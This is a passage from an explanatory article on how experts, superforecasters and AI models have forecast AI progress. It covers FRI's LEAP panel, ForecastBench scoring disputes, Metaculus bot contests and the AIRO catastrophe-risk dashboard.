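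Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Many other panelists with low forecasts mentioned the rule too, so their numbers partly reflect how long they expected the institute to take. That makes it hard to say how far they underestimated AI, but other people underestimated it more. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

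The table compares LEAP's median expert forecasts with results from FRI and from Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist who scored his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. FrontierMath consists of unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists days, and the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro consists of programming problems. METR's time horizon is the length of software task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

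| Question | Median expert forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 18% in 2030 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |

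The clearest miss was on FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for the end of 2030, but AI passed 90% more than four years before then. The public had expected 50%.

FRI acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert substantially underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro. Todd puts the top score even higher than 33%, at 53% by the end of 2025. But a reader commented under FRI's post that the hard set had only 15 problems, so the 33% came from five correct answers and each further one would add almost seven points. The forecasts were still much too low, but the exact size of the error is not very informative.

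The figure for work hours is harder to interpret. Todd says most forecasters were too low because they expected 4% by the end of 2025. However, FRI had shown them a starting figure of 2%, which came from an early version of a study and was later revised to about 4.1%. Anyone who went from 2% to 4% was predicting that AI use would double. If the 5.7% figure comes from the revised series, use grew by about 40%, so these forecasters overestimated growth even though their final figure was too low.

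Revenue was also higher than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. He thinks his own forecast of $225 billion may be too high, but two of his other forecasts were much too low. He concludes that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that most other people underestimated the pace of progress. His conclusion conflicts with one of LEAP's first results, in which the median expert expected much less progress than those leaders did.

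Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030, so he has some stake in this conclusion. Any early scoring is also biased, because a benchmark score can exceed a 2030 forecast in 2026, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until 2030. The misses known so far will therefore mostly be underestimates, even if the whole set turns out to be more balanced. For instance, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from about 0.27% at the end of 2024. Mayland, who gave more weight to regulation and manufacturing, said 2.2%.

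Forecasts about the wider economy have done better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and in October 2026 he judged that none had appeared. LEAP's median expert forecast that white-collar employment would still grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% on the previous trend. The claim about GDP covers only the effects of using AI. Building AI is already a large part of the economy, and Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025.

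### How the panel's views changed in 2026

In April and May 2026, FRI repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed.

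The gap between experts and superforecasters therefore halved in nine months. Months of debate in the XPT had barely narrowed the two groups' disagreements, so watching AI improve may persuade people more than arguing about it. But the question was about how much AI will matter, and people can agree on that while still disagreeing about whether it is dangerous.

In the same wave, FRI asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. FRI defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Together, these figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Because the question was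 new, the answers can't show whether the panel's AGI dates have changed.

One forecast about METR's time horizon was nearly out of date before the survey ended. AI's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and METR published a result of 3.1 hours on May 8, three days before the survey closed. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2028.

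In May and June 2026, FRI asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves, according to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The AI specialists in the XPT had given a 12% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, without assuming anything about the speed of progress. LEAP's experts gave a lower chance even when FRI told them to assume rapid progress. This fits the suspicion that the XPT attracted unusually worried specialists, though LEAP's experts also include many people who don't specialise in AI.

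The experts and superforecasters thought a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both gave an even chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. FRI decided that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

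FRI has also studied AI's economic effects in a separate project. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), including economists from Yale, Toronto and Virginia, collected forecasts for the US economy. LEAP asked a related question about economies around the world in June and July 2026. FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. For developing economies, the forecast was close to 6%, not much above their 4.4% growth in 2025. Some panelists feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual way for poor countries to catch up.

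## Testing AI models as forecasters

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so FRI also tests whether AI models could do some of the forecasting. Earlier researchers had tested models on events that happened after the models' training data ended. Those tests soon went out of date because newer models' training data might include the answers. *ForecastBench* (2024), by Karger, Chen and colleagues, introduced a test made up entirely of questions about future events.

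Every two weeks FRI issues a new set of questions, 500 in the current version. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from regularly updated sources such as economic statistics, share prices, records of armed conflict and Wikipedia. One from September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The other half are "market" questions, such as whether anyone will set foot on Mars by 2030, and come from four forecasting platforms where people have already placed bets or given probabilities. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

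The human scores come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 200 questions. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096. The median forecasts of 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. That model had access to the platforms' forecasts on the market questions. The best model without those forecasts scored 0.136.

### Comparing people who answered different questions

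The first scores were easy to compare because everyone had answered the same 200 questions. The models have since received new questions every two weeks, but the superforecasters have answered none of them. A model that happened to get easy questions would look better than it was. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger switched to a difficulty-adjusted Brier score in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025).

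For dataset questions, the method treats each score as the sum of a forecaster part, a question part and luck. Suppose Dana answers only an easy question and scores 0.04, Eli answers only a hard one and scores 0.20, and Fay answers both, scoring 0.05 on the easy question and 0.25 on the hard one. Fay's scores suggest that the hard question adds 0.20 to anyone's score compared with the easy one. Relative to the average of the two questions, the easy question's part is −0.10 and the hard question's is +0.10. Subtracting these parts gives Dana 0.14, Eli 0.10 and Fay 0.15, so Eli is the best forecaster of the three, even though Dana's raw score was lower.

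The correction works only if Fay is about equally skilled at both questions. The real calculation helps by using many forecasters, but GPT-4.5 (released in February 2025) had no questions in common with the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues had to compare them through a chain of other models whose questions overlapped, and that chain gets longer with each new generation of models.

For market questions, FRI measures difficulty by how wrong the market was. It takes a forecast's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A forecast equal to that price scores zero, and a negative score means the forecast beat the market. FRI then adds a constant to return the scores to a familiar scale. The constant changes as more questions resolve. The superforecasters' published score therefore changes even though their forecasts are fixed, and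 only scores from the same date are comparable.

### From a clear gap to near-parity

In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The public's median forecast had fallen in a year from second place, behind the superforecasters, to 22nd. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Bastani and colleagues estimated that, if this trend continued, the models would match the superforecasters' score in November 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028). They also opened the leaderboard to outside teams, who could add web search, extra training or combinations of models.

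By March 2026 the gap was 0.103 to 0.086, and the estimated date had slipped to March 2027. It became May 2027 when Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced a new scale, the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

On this scale, perfect forecasts score 100% and always answering 50% scores 50%. The ranking stays the same, but a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other, which is why the date moved. The three also wrote that the index still rewards honest forecasts. A reader doubted this, and the reader is right for a single question. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects an index of 58% if she forecasts 70%, but 70% if she forecasts 100%. Over hundreds of questions, the problem almost disappears.

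In July, FRI published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. FRI could not distinguish the system's accuracy from the superforecasters', with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally good, chance alone would put the superforecasters at least this far ahead 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

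Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. A ten-question test would rarely detect a difference between superforecasters and even a mediocre model. To show equality, FRI would have to choose a gap too small to matter, say 0.01, and show that the data rule out anything larger. That is hard with these data, because the 95% interval for the superforecasters' score in the launch paper ran from 0.076 to 0.116. The uncertainty on either side was as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025. Karger and colleagues could still detect a gap of 0.026 because people and models had answered the same questions, which cancels out much of the luck. Comparisons with newer models lack that advantage, so FRI's word "likely" is about right.

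The October extrapolation did well as a forecast. July 2026 was four months before its central date and well inside its interval, though an interval two years wide is hard to miss. The March revision moved the date in the wrong direction. Both extrapolations predicted when the scores would be equal, and the July p-values suggest that the superforecasters were still slightly ahead overall, so one could fairly say that the date had not yet arrived. The models behind the October trend also had only basic prompts and no news, while outside teams built the July leaders with any aids they chose. Bastani and colleagues had warned that such aids would probably help.

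Survey respondents predicted later dates than the trend line did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a LEAP survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Beating the benchmark is a stricter test than parity, but all three dates now look too late.

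### Is the comparison fair?

Good Judgment Inc, the forecasting company Tetlock co-founded, is the most persistent critic. It has a commercial reason to dispute claims that AI can match superforecasters, but it also knows how superforecasters work and credits FRI with being open about the benchmark's limits.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026, criticizes FRI for comparing constantly improving machines with "a frozen July 2024 snapshot" of people working largely alone. FRI does compare newer models with the 2024 human forecasts, and it acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. But the claim that people worked largely alone is overstated. Karger and colleagues report that about halfway through the nine days, the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. Still, each question drew only about eight forecasts.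 According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, a basic commercial job uses at least 16 people, who can update their forecasts as news comes in.

A reader of the forum version of FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future* raised the opposite objection, that the comparison favored the superforecasters. Their score comes from the group's median forecast, which usually beats most of the group's members, while GPT-4.5 forecast alone. The objection was fair in 2025, but it applies much less to the 2026 result because Cassi's system combines several models.

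New human forecasts would be better evidence than this argument. FRI promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but it appears to have published no results by early December. Superforecasters can now use AI too, so FRI may find it hard to work out from that round how well humans would score without it.

Good Judgment also suspects the leading systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from the day it draws up the questions, about ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. When FRI's own test models aren't given the price, they have done little better than answering 50% every time. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) puts their typical Brier Index on market questions at 51.5% without the price and 68.1%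 with it.

The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". More importantly, copying even the latest price gives an adjusted score of only zero. Dominus calculated that Cassi's system scored −0.0220 and the superforecasters −0.0173, both better than a pure copier, since lower is better. Of the 527 entrants with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

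Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market significantly. Dominus considers this reading fair because FRI and Good Judgment had singled out the two beforehand. That is doubtful for Cassi, since FRI had chosen it for its high score on largely the same questions, and the best of several hundred entrants has usually been lucky as well as good. The system could also be drawing on several markets at once. An earlier Cassi entry was named "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests that it adjusted crowd forecasts. That would be a sensible way to forecast, but less useful where no crowd forecasts exist.

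FRI also announced in July that Cassi's system had become the first AI to overtake the superforecasters on market questions. Its lead is only 0.0047 on the adjusted scale, and the superforecasters' score is based on 57 resolved questions. Dominus's 95% intervals for the two scores overlap almost completely.

Good Judgment also objects to the choice of questions. It says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, and often want a range of outcomes rather than a yes or no. FRI values the market questions because they often require judgement about unusual events, but its examples included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. Dominus's figures partly support Good Judgment's complaint. In half the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd already thought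 the outcome nearly certain. FRI plans to add questions answered with a range of values.

Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions as evidence for the value of human judgement. An AI system in the test matched the market but relied heavily on market data. Superforecasters held their forecast at 100% before the rate cut in September 2025, while the market was in the low 90s. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% for an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.0064, so it would take many such cases to demonstrate skill. The company also says AI has not equalled superforecasters in its client work, although it admits that the sample is small.

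The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having professional forecasters and AI systems, which it calls bots, answer new questions in the same season. A positive score means the bots won:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
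| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be chance (two-sided p = 0.935). The professionals still took the top four individual places. Neither the spring nor the summer 2026 contest supports the finding that professionals led "by a large margin", which Good Judgment attributed to Metaculus in July. The contests don't prove that bots and professionals are equally good either, since the 95% interval in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* ran from bots trailing by 4.87 points to bots leading by 2.37.

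The best AI systems therefore came close to skilled humans on two quite different tests in 2026. Some sceptics have changed their minds, including the forecaster Robert de Neufville. He had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says he now thinks they are close. He has been working with an AI forecasting company, so he is not neutral either.

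### AI forecasts of catastrophe

In September 2026 FRI began using AI models to forecast the kinds of risks covered by the XPT. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) collects probabilities of various disasters from four leading models and publishes the unweighted median. According to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the dashboard runs weekly, and each model does its own web research and gives a short explanation. Because models don't get tired, FRI can ask them about dozens of outcomes and dates, and ask again when the news changes.

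At launch the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives these medians for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

| By the end of | Caused by AI | Any cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The models' median forecast of a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was about three times the 2% given by LEAP's experts. Opus 5's forecast was 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%. Because the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, the other two forecasts must have been between about 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5's forecast was therefore much lower than the rest, and replacing a single model could noticeably change the median even if nothing had happened in the world. All four models also come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and models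 with similar training may make similar mistakes.

The models also forecast the best score AI will reach in six months on a capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from benchmark results. They then estimate the risk assuming that score is higher or lower than forecast. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

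FRI points to the ForecastBench result as some reason to take these numbers seriously, but the evidence is indirect. The systems that matched superforecasters were specialised entries such as Cassi's, while AIRO uses general models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised ones, a gap that may soon close. A bigger problem is that ForecastBench's questions differ from AIRO's.

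Most ForecastBench results so far come from questions that resolved within months, about things with long data series or active markets. Neither exists for an AI catastrophe, where the closest thing to a market price is other people's published estimates, including those from FRI's own surveys. The models can find these estimates when they search the web, and if they rely on them as GPT-4.5 relied on market prices, AIRO is partly a summary of human opinion. Short-run scores can't show whether 6% by 2050 is a better forecast than 2%, and in the XPT, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no relation to their views on long-term risk.

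Forecasts of AI risk also depend on forecasts of AI progress, which have often been too low. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In September, OpenAI published its solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes.

Models have been particularly weak on conditional questions. The 2024 version of ForecastBench asked them about pairs of events, including the chance that both would happen. With these pairs included, the best model's overall score was 0.130. The superforecasters didn't answer the paired questions, but multiplying their separate probabilities, as if the events were unrelated, gave them an overall score of 0.076. The gap between the two scores is about twice the gap on ordinary questions alone. According to Alexander, FRI tested conditional forecasts again about a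 year before his November 2026 article and found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The people he spoke to at FRI thought models were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions and would catch up gradually. They would not guess how models compared with an average smart person, but they expected a new benchmark to give a better measure within months.

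A conditional forecast can be accurate without showing cause and effect. If the risk is higher in futures where AI scores rise quickly, the reason could be the capabilities themselves or something that tends to accompany them, such as a race between companies. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to slow AI down. FRI is using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, to study whether models can tell causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times, then compare the forecast with the change's actual effect.
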